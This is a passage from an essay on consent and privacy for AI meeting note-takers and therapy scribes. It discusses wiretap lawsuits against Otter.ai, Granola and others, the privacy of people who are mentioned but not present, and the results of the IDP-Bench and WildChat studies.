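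The ruling doesn't establish that Otter broke the law. At this stage, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026). Someone who asks a question at a large public webinar will probably find it harder to claim such an expectation than someone who tells two colleagues about an illness.

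Other Californian cases have treated the vendor's interests similarly. Goodwin (2025) reports that in *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025), a federal court held that an AI voice product could count as a third-party wiretap if it had the "capability" to use the data for its provider's benefit. Another judge took this approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about an AI system that took phone orders for Domino's. Wilson Sonsini (2025) notes that the judge relied partly on the plaintiff's quotations from ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, which described how the system learned from customers' calls.

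If courts apply the same reasoning to scribes, a vendor that keeps therapy transcripts for product research takes a legal risk that the therapist's tick does little to reduce. Under the capability approach, turning retention off may not be enough either, because the vendor could turn it back on. A contract that forbids research use would give the vendor a better argument that it acts only for the therapist, and would protect the client more than another consent box.

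ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) advises companies whose products depend on other people's consent either to get it themselves or to make the product unusable without it. The therapist's scribe seems to follow the second option, since it won't start until she ticks the box, but this only ensures that she says she has the client's consent. To do more, the vendor would have to let the client answer on her own phone or a tablet in the room.

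### A note-taker that guests can't see

Guests can at least notice Otter's bot. Corporate lawyers have started removing AI note-takers before their meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites The New York Times. But Granola, a rival tool, adds no bot to the meeting. It transcribes the audio from the user's own microphone and speakers.

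The plaintiffs in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in California on 30 July 2026, argue that people can't consent to a tool they don't know is there. They quote Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Barnes & Thornburg explain that Granola can post a message in the meeting chat or add a watermark to the user's video, but that both are off by default. Granola leaves it to customers to decide what notice or consent they need. It says it doesn't save the audio.

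On its free and business plans, Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the user opts out. Bleicher and Landis point out that participants without accounts cannot opt out. Even the user's opt-out may come too late for data already used, because Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that nobody can extract data from a model once training is complete. A guest who learned of the recording a month later could ask the user to delete the transcript, but might not be able to undo the training.

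The one-party rule is an obstacle to the federal claim, because the Granola user consented. The plaintiffs rely on an exception for people who intercept a conversation to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Barnes & Thornburg doubt this will work, since the federal appeals court for the region requires a wrongful purpose beyond the interception itself. But they wrote before news of the Otter ruling, which let a federal wiretap claim go ahead. If the federal claim fails, guests outside California may have a much weaker case.

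Guests may also struggle to show that a tool harmed them. In July 2026, a federal judge dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The judge also refused to consider an order against Google, since the plaintiffs could switch the features off. They have since amended their complaint. A guest in a Granola user's meeting can't switch the tool off, so the judge's second reason shouldn't count against her.

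Disclosure solves part of the problem. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an experimental AI agent that listens to a video meeting and sometimes speaks. It appears in the list of participants under its own name, and its designers treat joining the meeting after disclosure as consent. This is a form of notice and choice. It may be fair to a guest who can easily decline, but an employee whose manager has called the meeting can't easily leave. Jarvis can also raise a hand and wait for the group to let it speak, which gives the group control over when it talks, but by then it has already been listening.

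Hosts have a practical reason not to ask everyone. In the New York study, 18% of patients did not agree to a scribe after a brief description. If meeting guests were equally reluctant and decided independently, at least one guest in a group of ten would not agree about 86% of the time. The real figure for business meetings is probably lower, but requiring all ten guests to agree will often mean that somebody has to take notes by hand. That is a small burden when the conversation is about someone's health or job, but it is harder to justify for a discussion of next week's delivery schedule.

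### The husband who isn't there

A host can at least ask the guests for their consent. But suppose one of the therapist's clients spends a session talking about her husband's gambling, which he has hidden from the bank where he works. He isn't in the room and may not know she is in therapy.

The therapist can't ask for his consent without revealing that his wife is her client. If he is violent, a phone call from the therapist could put his wife in danger. If his refusal counted, he could also stop his wife from getting help with the problems he had caused. Therapy would be impossible if it required the consent of everyone clients discuss. If each of the therapist's 25 clients talked about ten people in a year, she would have to trace 250 parents, bosses, friends and former partners.

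Such a rule would also be wrong in principle. The gambling is part of the wife's life as well as the husband's, and he has no right to stop her from discussing it in confidence. Clients were free to talk about other people in therapy long before anyone recorded it, and a consent rule for AI scribes shouldn't take that freedom away.

But her freedom to confide in a therapist doesn't give her authority over every later use of his details. She talks about him because she needs help, and the therapist protects him to some extent by keeping the conversation confidential. A vendor that drafts the note and then deletes the recording can be part of that arrangement, like a secretary who types a doctor's letters. Product research falls outside it because the wife doesn't need the research to get help. By ticking the box, she can waive her own objection to the research but not his.

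The husband has no general veto over his wife's story. She could publish a memoir that tells the whole world about the gambling, which is a good reason to question why she couldn't let a software company study one transcript. But she would choose what to reveal in a memoir, and her husband could read it, answer it or sue. A transcript contains whatever she said while she was upset, and he will never see it. Limits on what the vendor may keep would protect him without restricting what she can say.

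Removing his name might not be enough, because a colleague could still recognise him from the town, the children's ages and the date he took out a second mortgage.

### Interdependent privacy

Researchers use the term "interdependent privacy" for situations in which one person's privacy depends on what other people choose to share. Someone who uploads her contact list, for example, gives away the details of everyone on it. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) summarises a framework by Kamleitner and Mitchell that divides the protection of others into three steps. People must realise that data is being transferred, recognise that it concerns someone else, and respect that person's interests. The therapist in the running example fails at the first step because she never opened her settings.

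Hussain and colleagues also cite a study by Franz and Benlian, which found that people shared less about others when they were more aware of the consequences. That effect is helpful when people are deciding whether to share their contact lists, but it could be harmful in therapy. A client who starts to worry about privacy may not mention her husband's gambling, even if she came to discuss it. It would be better for the therapist and the vendor to take responsibility for protecting his privacy.

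People tell chatbots a lot about others. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations with older GPT models. Its creators gave people free access to the chatbot if they agreed to share their conversations. One user pasted in a recommendation letter that contained a student's marks. Another described a girlfriend's video with another boy, and a third wrote about feeling lonely during their parents' divorce. The users had agreed to share, but nobody had asked the student, the girlfriend or the parents.

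In a sample of 5,000 WildChat conversations, detection software flagged personally identifiable information in over 70% of users' queries, even though the dataset's creators had already tried to remove it. That figure overstates the danger, because the software also counted the names of organisations and fictional characters. The figure also doesn't separate users' own details from other people's. But the software missed sensitive material that contained no names, such as drug habits and sexual preferences. A vendor that removes names, dates and places from therapy transcripts could leave the same kind of material behind.

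A clinic might hope AI could find and protect the people its clients mention. Hussain and colleagues tested part of this ability with IDP-Bench, a set of 97 invented scenarios in which someone is about to share information that concerns several people, such as a group photo or meeting notes. They asked eight openly available models whom the information was about, what it would reveal and whether sharing it would be appropriate.

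| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the information belongs to several people | Six of eight models scored above 90% |
| Name the other people affected | Seven of eight scored below 74%; the best scored about 80% |
| Judge whether sharing is appropriate | Five of eight scored below 77%; the two largest Qwen models scored 91–96% |

The models were much better at detecting that other people were involved than at identifying them. A filter must identify them, because it can't remove the husband's details without determining which ones are his. Even at the best model's rate, it would fail to identify the people affected in about one scenario in five.

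The high scores also call for caution because the right answer was always "yes" to the question about shared ownership and always "no" to the question about appropriateness, so a model that objected to everything would have got full marks on both. The models tested, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, are well behind today's best, which would probably do better. None of the scenarios tested whether a model could edit an hour of therapy without spoiling the note.

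Few researchers have built tools for people in the husband's position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of AI assistants that involve people besides their main user. Of the 118 risks it identifies, researchers had built or tested responses to 32 and had only suggested responses to another 70. Existing tools for bystanders mainly limit what a device captures, for example by filtering out the voices of people nearby. Such a filter wouldn't help the husband, because the voice describing his gambling is his wife's.

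Chen and colleagues also describe how an AI agent with access to someone's messages, calendar and documents can combine scattered details to infer sensitive facts about that person's relatives. A year of therapy sessions could support similar inferences. If the wife mentioned a late mortgage payment in one session and a missing car in another, the two details together could reveal the gambling even if she never used the word. This is a good reason not to let a vendor link one client's transcripts over time, although the same link would let the vendor find and delete them.

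### What each view offers the husband

Even if a recorded click is sufficient consent, the wife's click does not protect her husband. It may settle what the clinic owes her, but he has not authorised anyone to consent for him. A defender of checkbox consent could answer that he has no claim to waive, because she may discuss her marriage with whomever she likes. That answer is convincing for her conversation with the therapist, but much less so for the vendor's research.

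A clearer request would help the husband a little. When the company asks to keep a copy, it could add the sentence "This covers what you say about other people." Some clients would then think of their families and say no. But his wife would still make the decision, and she might be furious with him that day. The sentence should appear only beside the question about the company's copy, so that it doesn't discourage her from speaking freely in the session.

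Legal duties would protect him far more, because they don't depend on anyone asking him. A deletion deadline and a ban on secondary use would protect his details as much as hers, and he wouldn't have to learn that she was in therapy. Contextual integrity also supports such duties, since it treats the people she mentions as subjects of the information too. But they would be difficult to enforce. He can't complain about a transcript he has never heard of, so a regulator would have to inspect vendors without waiting for complaints.

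A patient panel that includes people who aren't clients could represent people like him, and a consent assembly could do the same for a whole country. Neither would have his consent, but the panel could persuade the clinic to turn off retention for every client without waiting for a new law.

The therapist can change the setting herself today, without anyone's consent. The vendor would still hold the transcript for a few days while she finished the note, so the husband would not be completely safe, but it would make no permanent copy of what his wife said about him.
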